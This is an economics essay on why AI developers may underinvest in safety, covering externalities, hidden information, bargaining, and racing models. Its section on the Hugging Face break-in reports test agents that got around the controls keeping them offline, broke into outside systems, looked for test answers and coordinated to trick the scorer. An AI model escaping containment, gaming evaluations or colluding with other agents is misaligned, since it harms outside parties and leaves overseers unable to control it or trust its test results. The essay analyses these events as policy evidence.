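# Externalities and asymmetric information in AI development: why developers may underinvest in safety, and the economic remedies

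## Why private and social incentives for AI safety can differ

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it and that its price does not reflect. Asymmetric information means that one side of a dealing knows something relevant that the other does not. Economists developed these ideas to explain things like factory smoke and the poor quality of used cars. Since at least 2019, researchers have also used them to argue that companies developing artificial intelligence may spend too little on making it safe.

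A precaution is any costly step a developer takes to lower the chance or size of harm, such as testing a model for longer, guarding it better against theft or delaying its release. A developer takes too little precaution when a further step would save society more than it costs, but the developer has no reason to take it.

### Private cost, social cost and externalities

The private cost of an action is what it costs the person or company that decides on it, and the social cost is what it costs everyone, including that person or company. When a baker sells a loaf, the two are nearly the same because the baker pays for the flour and labour. They differ when somebody outside the sale bears part of the cost and nobody compensates them.

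The distinction comes from the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920); the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, traces it to an earlier version of the book, *Wealth and Welfare* (1912). Pigou described a person who, while doing a paid service for a second person, incidentally does "disservices" to others who cannot enforce compensation. One of his examples was factory smoke, which damaged buildings and vegetables and raised the neighbours' bills for laundry and artificial light. He listed smoke prevention alongside the lamps that householders hang at their front doors, which also light the street. In both cases, whoever pays gets only part of the benefit and so buys too little. The argument about AI applies the same reasoning to spending on safety.

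Pigou did not use the word "externality", as Faivre and Cen point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026); it came later. They define externalities as uncompensated costs to third parties that neither market prices nor the people causing them fully absorb, and add that economists have no single agreed definition.

### A numerical example

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model. The numbers here are invented to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of any real system's risk.

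Suppose a model release carries a 1% chance of causing $500bn of harm to outsiders, meaning people who neither built the model nor bought it. The expected harm is 1% of $500bn, or $5bn. A precaution costing $1bn that halved the chance to 0.5% would save society an expected $2.5bn, for a net gain of $1.5bn.

The developer, however, would bear only 5% of the harm, say, through damages paid to some of the victims. The precaution would therefore save it 5% of $2.5bn, or $0.125bn. That is an eighth of what the precaution costs, so the developer declines to take it.

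Write C for the cost of the precaution, d for the fall in the probability of harm (here 0.005), H for the harm and s for the share of it that the developer bears. Two conditions then stand side by side:

- Society gains from the precaution if C < d × H. In the example, $1bn is less than $2.5bn.
- The developer gains from the precaution if C < s × d × H. In the example, $1bn is more than $0.125bn.

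The private and social conditions differ only in s, the share of the harm that the developer bears. If the developer bore all of it, s would be 1 and the conditions would be the same. At 5%, the developer rejects every precaution that reduces expected harm by this amount and costs between $0.125bn and $2.5bn, although each would leave society better off. The developer would gain from the $1bn precaution only if its share of the harm rose above 40%.

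This simplified account assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities and judges a gamble by its expected value, and that the precaution earns the developer nothing else, such as extra sales to cautious customers. It also assumes that the developer could pay its share, which may not be true if the harm is very large.

Economists measure the gap against the first best, the outcome a fully informed planner would choose to maximise total welfare. The first best can still leave some risk. In the example, the planner takes the $1bn precaution and accepts the remaining 0.5% chance. The planner would reject a second measure that halved the chance again for $2bn, because it would reduce expected harm by only $1.25bn.

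The gap between private and social cost affects the decision to release a model as well as the care that goes into it. Even with the precaution, the release costs society $3.5bn in expectation ($1bn for the precaution and $2.5bn of remaining harm), so the planner would approve it only if its benefits exceeded that. The developer faces an expected cost of only $0.25bn if it releases without the precaution, so any profit above that is reason enough to release.

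### Bargaining between developers and outsiders

If the precaution is worth enough to outsiders, they could in principle pay for it. Pigou had observed that a contract between buyer and seller cannot remove this kind of divergence, because the harm falls on outsiders. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase considered what would happen if those outsiders could join the bargaining.

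Coase's example was a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbouring farmer's crops. Suppose a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, the steer costs him $3. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to do without the steer, so he gives up $3 by keeping it. His cost and the size of his herd are the same either way, and the law determines only who pays whom. Coase also insisted that the problem is reciprocal, since protecting the farmer means harming the cattle-raiser. Likewise, delaying an AI model to protect outsiders harms the developer and the customers waiting for it.

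In the example, outsiders bear 95% of the harm, so the precaution is worth $2.375bn to them. Taking it would leave the developer $0.875bn worse off. If outsiders paid the developer any amount between those two sums to take the precaution, both sides would be better off.

This argument assumes that bargaining is free, which Coase himself called "a very unrealistic assumption". The parties must find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. He noted that smoke may affect "a vast number of people", too many and too varied for private arrangements to be practical. Similarly, the possible victims of a failing AI system might be most of the public.

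### Incentives and information

Asymmetric information can prevent outsiders from paying a developer to be safer. Suppose the outsiders manage to organise and pay the developer $1bn to take the precaution, but cannot see whether it does so. If the developer spends the $1bn on the precaution, it comes out ahead only by the $0.125bn it saves in expected damages, whereas if it breaks its word, it keeps the whole $1bn. Outsiders who foresee this will not pay.

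Economists call this problem hidden action, because one side cannot see how much care the other takes. The resulting drop in care is called moral hazard, a term from insurance, where it refers to people taking less care because someone else will cover their losses.

Hidden action is a separate problem from the developer's small share of the harm. If everyone could observe the developer's safety work in full detail, but no payment or penalty depended on what they saw, the developer would still decline the precaution, which costs $1bn and would save it only $0.125bn. If nobody could observe the work but the developer bore the whole harm, it would take the precaution unprompted, because doing so would save it $2.5bn. The 5% share therefore weakens the developer's incentive to take care, while hidden action is an information problem. In this example, it matters when outsiders try to reward care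 or punish the lack of it, because they can't see how much care the developer took.

Hidden information concerns facts, such as the results of a model's safety tests, rather than conduct. One side knows these facts and the other cannot see them. Suppose two developers' models perform equally well, but tests show a 1% chance of disaster for one and 0.1% for the other. Customers who cannot tell the models apart will pay the same for both, so the safer developer earns nothing extra for the added safety.

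The classic analysis is George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after American slang for bad cars. Akerlof supposed that the values of used cars to their owners are spread evenly between 0 and 2, that only the owner knows a car's quality, and that any car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At a price of 1, only the owners of cars worth 1 or less to them will sell. The average car on offer is worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, which is less than the price. The same happens at every other price, so nobody trades, even though every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Sellers of better cars withdraw because buyers cannot recognise quality, a problem called adverse selection.

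Akerlof noted that when buyers judge quality by the market average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group rather than to the seller who provides it, so private and social returns differ. Hidden information alone can therefore create this gap, even when only customers are harmed.

### The ideas in writing on AI safety

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, made an early application of the economics of product safety to AI. They began with the standard result that companies will invest the socially optimal amount in safety if markets work well and both companies and consumers know a product's expected harm. They then listed reasons to doubt that AI meets those conditions. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and developers and regulators may not be able to measure it well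 either. Harm can also fall on third parties, as when software that predicts reoffending is biased against defendants, who had no part in buying it.

Askell and colleagues mostly assumed that companies care only about profit. They used this assumption as a kind of worst case and did not believe it was true. Their main concern was competition, which can further weaken the incentive to be careful.

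Legal scholars and tax specialists have since adopted the same vocabulary, but they don't always mean the same thing by it. In a 2024 law-review article on what he called "algorithmic black swans" (rare, very harmful events caused by AI), Noam Kolt described underinvestment in safety as a market failure caused by pressure to outpace rivals and by developers being unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, also include private costs that firms have not learned to measure, and argue that the resulting uncertainty discourages business customers from adopting AI. Unmeasured private costs could be a problem even without an externality, since the firm that misjudges the risk also suffers the loss. Faivre and Cen consider a wider range of effects, including electricity prices near data centres and the displacement of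 workers as well as catastrophic risk.

The literature also distinguishes between ex ante and ex post instruments, which are rules that governments and courts might use. Ex ante instruments apply before harm occurs, such as requiring a test before release, while ex post instruments apply afterwards, such as making the developer pay damages. The two require different information. In the example, an ex ante rule has to be based on the 1% chance and on whether the developer took the precaution, which outsiders may be unable to see. An ex post rule can be applied once the harm has occurred, but somebody must then trace the harm to its source, and the $500bn will already have been lost.

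### The general argument

The case for expecting too little precaution can be set out in four premises and a conclusion.

1. Much of the harm that an AI system might cause would fall on outsiders.
2. Developers respond to their private payoffs when they decide how much precaution to take.
3. Outsiders cannot observe how much care a developer takes.
4. Bargaining and reputation do not close the gap between private and social payoffs.

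Conclusion: left to themselves, developers will take less precaution than the first best requires.

Premises 1 and 2 create the gap. Premise 1 makes s smaller than 1, and under premise 2 the developer decides by the condition that contains s. Premise 2 requires only that private payoffs weigh enough to change some decisions, so it can hold even if developers care about other people.

Premise 4 is needed because the gap might close without government intervention. Bargaining would close it as Coase described. Reputation would close it by raising s, because a careless developer would lose customers and so bear more of the harm it caused. In the example, reputation would have to bring the developer's total expected loss from a disaster, including damages and lost business, above $200bn before it took the precaution. That is 40% of the harm.

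Premise 3 is one reason to believe premise 4, because people cannot enforce a bargain over care they cannot see, and developers cannot build a reputation on it. Even if everyone could see how much care developers took, bargaining would still require millions of potential victims to find one another and agree on what to pay.

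## Harm to outsiders: what counts as an externality of AI development

The argument that AI developers are likely to take too little precaution rests on the assumption that much of the harm from AI would fall on outsiders, which is true of only some harms. Several losses that people blame on AI are not externalities, and remedies designed for externalities may not suit them.

### Who bears the harm

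The simplest case is harm to a paying customer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot offers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. If the agency knows how often the chatbot makes such mistakes, it will pay the developer less for the underlying model, which gives the developer a reason to fix them. If the agency doesn't know, the market may still fail, but because of hidden information rather than an externality.

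Users can also harm themselves by misjudging or neglecting what a product does to them. Economists call this harm an internality. Suppose someone pays $20 a month for a companion chatbot and gets $30 worth of enjoyment from it, but doesn't notice that it costs him $25 a month in lost sleep and neglected friends. He is $15 a month worse off and keeps paying. As with an externality, the person deciding leaves out a cost, but here the cost is his own, so a warning might be enough to change his mind. Internalities can also occur when the developer hides nothing, just as many smokers know the risks printed on the packet and still smoke.

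Other harms fall on third parties. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, Khaleej Times, 2026). If the company did fail to report it and this contributed to the deaths, the failure harmed people outside the dealings between OpenAI and its user, and the price of a subscription did not reflect that harm.

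Some harms could reach everyone at once, such as a pandemic engineered with a model's help. The victims would include customers and the developer's own staff, but most would be outsiders. A single incident can therefore impose private costs, internalities and externalities, so it is easier to classify each cost separately than to classify the whole incident.

### Losses through prices, and benefits to outsiders

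When a better model takes sales from rival developers, their shareholders, who are outsiders to those sales, lose money and nobody compensates them. Economists call this a pecuniary externality and class it separately because it works through prices. Suppose competition from AI lowers the price of a translation from $100 to $60. The translator loses $40 and the customer gains $40, so the total is unchanged. By contrast, when smoke dirties the neighbours' laundry, their loss has no matching gain for someone else.

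The same test separates price changes from real externalities in some of the effects that Faivre and Cen listed. If a data centre pushes up local electricity prices, households lose what the power companies gain. If a power station burns more gas to supply the data centre, the pollution is a real externality. The gains and losses from price changes cancel fully only where markets are otherwise competitive. With only a few sellers, a firm may spend too much on winning customers from the others.

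Outsiders can also benefit, as when a developer publishes a safety technique that other developers use without paying for it. Suppose the $1bn precaution from the earlier example were a technique that nine other developers, each about to make an equally risky release, could copy. It would save society $25bn in expected harm instead of $2.5bn, but the developer that paid for it would still save only $0.125bn, so it would still not fund the work. Research that others can copy is thus even more likely to go unfunded than a precaution that protects against one company's model.

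### Job loss, open weights and a shared catastrophe

The harm from job loss comes mostly through prices. When an employer replaces a worker with an AI system, the worker loses wages, and the employer or its customers save money. Other people can also bear costs, since taxpayers fund unemployment benefits and a town that loses its main employer may lose its shops as well. There may be a strong fairness case for compensating workers, but the wage loss itself doesn't show that developers take too little precaution.

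When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can be unclear whose activity caused a later harm. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Suppose a stranger removes the safeguards from a published model and uses it to defraud a pensioner. The pensioner's loss is an externality of the fraud, and also of publishing the weights to the extent that publication made the fraud more likely. If the stranger would have managed equally well with another model, publication added nothing to the expected harm. If publication raised the chance of the fraud from 1% to 3%, the expected loss from the extra two percentage points is part of the social cost of publishing, regardless of whom a court would blame.

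Open weights can benefit outsiders too. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines.

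A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the developer's staff and wipe out its shareholders' investment. Those losses are private costs and give the developer some reason to be careful, but the deaths of about eight billion other people would still be external costs.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and looked for the answers to the test. An inquiry by METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, and that they worked together for days on tricking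 the test's scorer (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI found that none of this improved their scores.

Hugging Face had no part in the test but bore much of the immediate cost. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists, while its teams worked around the clock. It did much of this before it knew who was responsible. Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’* relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise its agents were behind the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it.

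Other outsiders suffered smaller harms, all of which meet the definition of an externality. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts, a minor chore for each. The agents also got into five customer datasets, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report that draws on NBC News. OpenAI (2026) said in updates to its first statement on the incident that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services.

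OpenAI also had costs of its own. It spent 3 million GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on the investigation. Experts consulted for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) valued this computing power at $4m to $15m. Forlini cautioned that OpenAI may have taken it from its existing research budget. That would still be a cost, since the research had to wait. OpenAI also paused some of its training, moved staff to safety and security work, and tightened the isolation of its test systems, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research" in its own words.

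None of that spending compensated the victims, though OpenAI helped Hugging Face investigate and gave it access to models for improving its defences. But an expected loss of $10m affects OpenAI's incentives equally whether it comes from damages paid to victims or from delay. Two lawsuits may add to the total. Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI por dejar que sus agentes de IA* (2026) described one, filed by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Hugging Face is not a party to it. California filed the other in November 2026. OpenAI called the nonprofit's suit baseless and said that California was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab had found.

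It is harder to say whether OpenAI took too little care because others would bear the harm. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. It later concluded that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, and it now requires such monitoring for tests in which its most capable models use software tools. The argument about externalities predicts that developers will leave cheap precautions unused, but an ordinary mistake would look the same. One OpenAI team had seen some of the agents' behaviour in late May, and the managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp its significance. The case shows that testing a model can harm outsiders before anyone buys it, but it is weaker evidence about why the developer failed to prevent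 the harm.

### What avoiding a catastrophe is worth

The costs at Hugging Face were small beside those that most worry researchers. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates how much a society should pay to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. He starts with the roughly $10m per life that US government agencies use when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. On that basis, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000).

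Money might remove only part of the risk, so Jones asks when spending should stop. In his model, people give up some consumption now to lower a one-time risk of extinction some years ahead. They should keep spending until the last dollar costs them as much in lost consumption as it gains them in expected future life. That condition can be written as

m / (1 − m) = η × δ × v

Here m is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. For a rough lower bound, Jones sets η at 0.01, δ at 1% and v at 180, which is roughly $10 million divided by annual consumption of $56,000 per person. The product of the three is 0.018, so it would be worth spending about 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

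His full calculation lets each further dollar achieve less than the one before. The main assumptions are:

- Without any spending, there is a 1% risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years.
- Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk.
- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.

With these inputs, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, or about $13,400 per person per year. Spending this much would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. Counting a future population as large as the present one raises the best level to 29.5% of GDP.

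Jones is uncertain about the inputs, so he also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including a starting risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. It was zero in 33% of them, where the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. For example, lowering the starting risk to 0.1% without changing the other inputs reduces the best level of spending to zero.

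The estimate therefore depends heavily on the size of the risk and on how much spending can reduce it. For the size of the risk, Jones could cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates were 5% or 10%, well above his 1%. For the effectiveness of spending, he had to rely on what seemed plausible. Someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to buy safety could accept the rest of his method and conclude that society should spend very little.

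Jones's baseline is "selfish" only in the sense that it ignores future people. Its spending level is what everyone alive would choose if they decided together. In the model, the risk depends on total spending, so each person's dollar protects everybody. Someone deciding alone would count only his own protection and spend almost nothing. A company is in much the same position. Jones concludes that there are "huge externalities" to what AI labs do, and that some intervention could almost certainly make people better off without making anyone worse off.

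### Whether developers share enough of the danger

Developers and their families would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else, so they might seem to have enough reason to prevent it. We can check this with Jones's figures. Suppose the same $1bn precaution now halves a 1% chance of human extinction, and the developer employs 5,000 people and is worth $500bn.

At $10m per life, lowering the risk by half a percentage point is worth $50,000 to each employee, or $0.25bn to all of them together. It also saves the shareholders an expected $2.5bn, since they would lose the whole company in the disaster. The total is $2.75bn, so this developer takes the precaution without outside pressure, and the objection is right about precautions of this kind.

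Because developers share the danger, they are willing to pay for some safety, but they would reject a very large range of more expensive measures that are worthwhile for society. The same reduction in risk is worth about $17tn to 340 million Americans, and more to the world. If it required a delay that cost the developer $10bn in profits, the developer would refuse, although the benefit to Americans alone would be 1,700 times the cost.

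The calculation also assumes that the company's leaders believe the risk is 1%. If they believe it is 0.01%, the precaution is worth only $27.5m to the company, so they would not pay even $1bn for it. Their incentive weakens further if rivals would go ahead with equally dangerous models anyway, because one company's restraint then removes only part of the danger.

### Whether customers will pay for safety

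A developer might also take care because customers want safe products. Tsoy's paper examines this in a supply chain where one developer provides a language model to several competing firms, such as the travel agencies. Accidents cost these firms money through damaged reputations or penalties, but cost the developer nothing directly. The developer chooses how much safety training to do, which makes accidents rarer, and then bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model. Each firm can add its own safety training before it decides how much to sell.

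The firms that buy the model generally spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of the industry as a whole. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. It counts those sales as a gain, but the industry gains nothing when customers switch firms. If there are enough firms with similar enough products, they may even spend more than would maximise the sum of industry profits and consumers' gains from the products. Tsoy's formula implies that this cannot happen with two firms, but that with five it happens once product similarity passes about 0.6, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable).

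The developer, by contrast, may spend too little. Its training makes the model safer for every firm, but the firms pay it for only part of the benefit. Under a flat subscription fee, that part equals the developer's bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1 that works much like s, the developer's share of the harm in the earlier example. Suppose its bargaining power is one half and the benefit of its training grows with the square root of the amount. If the firms also do some training themselves, the developer does a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The firms' products may end up just as safe, because the firms make up the difference, but each firm pays separately for work that the developer could have done once for all of them.

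This supports relying on customers, at least for everyday errors such as bad advice or offensive answers. But Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the paper's main measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. Spending that looks excessive by that measure might not be excessive if the measure included this harm. The firms in the model also respond only to accidents that cost them something, so they have no reason to prevent an accident that harms a stranger but brings neither bad publicity nor a fine.

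Customers also had little influence over the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell. Investors may have had more, since OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and Forlini expected the company's handling of the incident to affect the share price. Pressure from investors gives a company some reason to avoid public scandals, but much less reason to prevent harm that nobody would trace back to it.

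### Whether the affected parties could bargain

The Hugging Face case was unusually well suited to the bargaining Coase described, at least once the harm had occurred. It had one main victim and one company responsible, and both admitted what had happened. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, flew to San Francisco to meet OpenAI's executives. He asked them to publish the records of the agents' actions and to commit $100m of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defences.

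OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when TechSpot reported on them. Infobae later reported that OpenAI had tried to invest $100m in Hugging Face after the attack, but that the talks ended without a deal. The investment would have differed from compensation because an investor normally receives a stake in return.

A settlement after the event can pay for damage, but it leads to more precaution only if developers expect to have to pay. To bargain for precaution directly, Hugging Face would have had to approach OpenAI before July, and it had no reason to think that OpenAI's tests threatened it. The owners of the four accounts on other services had even less reason to expect harm. An AI agent with access to the internet can harm almost anyone who has a computer connected to it, so neither developers nor potential victims know beforehand whom they should bargain with.

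The victims of a catastrophe are easy to identify because they include everyone, but each of them would do better to let the others pay to reduce the risk. By Jones's figures, halving a 1% risk of extinction is worth $50,000 to each American, yet one person's contribution hardly changes the risk, and the protection covers those who gave nothing. Economists call this free riding, and it would persist even if negotiating cost nothing and everyone could see exactly how much care the developer took, unless people could bind one another to contribute, as they do through taxes.

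## Competition between developers who share a risk

Competition often pushes developers to hurry, although customers and investors sometimes give them a reason to be careful. Writers on AI tend to call this pressure a "race to the bottom", as in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), which warns that companies may sacrifice safety to release the next product. The phrase combines two separate forces. One is the hazard externality, which is the danger that a developer's speed adds for others and that the developer leaves out of its decision. The other is the contest, which is the reward for arriving before rivals, largely at their expense.

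In the earlier example, a $1bn precaution would save society an expected $2.5bn but the developer only $0.125bn. Suppose the precaution also delays the release by three months, and the delay lowers the developer's chance of winning a $40bn market from 50% to 45%. The developer then loses another $2bn in expectation. Its rivals gain that $2bn, so the cost to society is still $1bn. If b stands for the business lost to rivals, the developer takes the precaution only if

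C + b < s × d × H

The hazard externality makes s small and the contest makes b large. Removing one of them may not be enough:

- With both at work, the developer would give up $3bn to save $0.125bn, so it refuses.
- If it bore the whole harm, it would give up $3bn to save $2.5bn, and would still refuse.
- If its rivals had to accept the same delay, b would be zero. It would give up $1bn to save $0.125bn, and would still refuse.
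- If it bore the whole harm and its rivals had to accept the same delay, it would give up $1bn to save $2.5bn, and would agree.

If the delay cost only $1bn in lost business, bearing the whole harm would be enough by itself. How much each force matters therefore depends on the numbers, which several economists have built models to work out.

### The first racing model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a widely cited 2016 paper, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled competing developers who each decide once how much safety to give up for speed. They looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only its own. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, the result is that each developer may rationally cut its own safety to win, even though this makes it quite likely that a disaster will happen and nobody will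 win.

Giving developers more information about their position in the race can raise the risk further. Suppose skipping some tests saves three months. A developer that knows it is a year ahead can run the tests and still win. If two developers learn they are level, each knows that running the tests could make it lose. A developer that learns it is two months behind knows that skipping the tests may be its only way to win. A developer that doesn't know its position can't tell whether skipping the tests would change the result, so it has less reason to skip them.

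Because each developer chooses only once, the model leaves out the possibility that rivals notice one developer slowing down and do the same. It also doesn't separate the hazard externality from the contest.

### How a month's delay can reduce the danger

Gan (2026) does separate them in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan models three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer, with the safety share fixed at 5%. At full speed, half the compute goes to capability research and the takeoff takes 18 months.

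The danger at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

Here λ is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, and F is capability, which runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a model with capability F. The second is the danger of building something untried, where k(F) is the danger per unit of capability gained and Ḟ is the speed of the gain. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies both dangers from then on by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

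Delay reduces danger by letting developers reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but increases it by keeping them at each level for longer. Gan calls the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay the "value of a month". At the racing pace it is 8.3%, meaning that a month's delay lowers the total of λ over the takeoff by 0.083. That total starts at 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe, so the month would bring the chance down to about 73%.

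This benefit depends on safety research making progress. If researchers learned nothing in the extra time, delay would only lengthen the exposure to risk, and neither competing nor cooperating developers would slow down in Gan's model. Someone who doubts that safety research can progress before more capable AI systems exist could accept Gan's equations and still reject the case for delay.

### Separating the two forces

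A developer compares the value of a month with what the month would cost it. Gan works out the lowest value at which developers would accept a further month in three situations:

- If all three developers follow a common rule that maximises their total payoff, they accept the month when its value exceeds 0.25%, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits.
- If each decides alone but speed does not affect who wins, the value must exceed 0.75%. One developer's delay makes all three safer, but it counts only a third of the benefit, so the benefit must be three times as large.
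- If speed also improves the chance of winning, the value must exceed 8.3%.

The last figure comes from the formula

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of developers, r is the discount rate, π is the prize as a share of the industry's total value (one half here) and κ measures how much a head start helps. Gan's κ is 0.075 per month. With it, a developer a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize instead of a third. The formula then gives 3 × 0.25% for discounting and the hazard externality together, and 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%, for the contest.

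The table shows the outcomes with each force present or absent. Gan reports all the figures except the 37 months in the second row, which follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Forces at work | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (racing) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
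| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The research shares fall so far because compute doubles every six months, which means a developer has to cut its share drastically to slow down much. Cutting the share from 50% to 25% delays the end of the takeoff by only about four months.

Removing the contest alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the danger in effect gives three times the weight to everything it gains from speed, including its better chance of the prize. Averaging the two orders, Gan attributes 65% of the gap to the contest.

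That share depends on how dangerous a full-speed takeoff would be. If the chance of catastrophe under racing is 25%, the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44% and the hazard externality's share rises.

### What Gan assumed

The 18 months, the 75% and the three developers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as illustrations. Gan also assumed that developers would put half their compute into capability research, then chose the value of κ that made this their best choice. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but does not measure how strong it is.

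If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push developers past the 50% share, even without competition. The survey medians of 5% and 10% that Jones cited are below this threshold. Gan argues, however, that the model's figure should be higher than general estimates of AI risk, because it assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens.

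The benchmark also leaves out most of the people at risk. Gan's common rule maximises the three developers' total payoff, so the "others" in the hazard externality are just the two rival companies. Each developer therefore bears a third of the harm counted, rather than the 5% in the earlier example. Including the public's losses would make the hazard externality larger, and a pace that suited the developers could still be too dangerous for everyone else. The benchmark also ignores what customers would lose by waiting almost six years for a technology they could have had in 18 months.

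### More competitors, and one that slows down

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe when developers race is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes to speed, and the danger rises. Above a critical market size, firms in the model race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can match people at most mental work) has a negative expected value for them.

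The two models differ on whether a single cautious developer would change its rivals' behaviour. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, when one developer slows down, its rivals slow down a little if the prize is large enough and speed up if it is smaller. The main scenario lies exactly on the boundary between these cases, so a small slowdown by one developer has no effect on its rivals. If one developer slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as if all three complied.

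Gan also considers an extreme form of openness in which developers publish every capability finding immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, so the contest would end. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's AI systems, so in Gan's model each developer would take into account all the danger its work adds to the industry. The three developers would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing that rule. In practice, developers publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign competitors would read whatever they published.

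### Whether developers could slow down together

In Gan's model, each developer chooses a fixed research share. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change how fast they advance their capabilities at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can occur only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does.

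The firms can race, or they can pace, which means keeping level with safety research. In the simplest case, a firm that is ahead of safety research faces a constant danger λ, and there are three possibilities:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. The extra growth from racing together is worth more to them than the danger.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last, and a race in which both always go at full speed cannot. A firm would gain by slowing down for a time even if its rival never did.
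- If λ lies in between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. The range between the boundaries is (1 − g)β wide, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. The incentive to race can be slight. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, a firm with a small lead earns only 1.5% less if it slows down while its rival races than if it races too.

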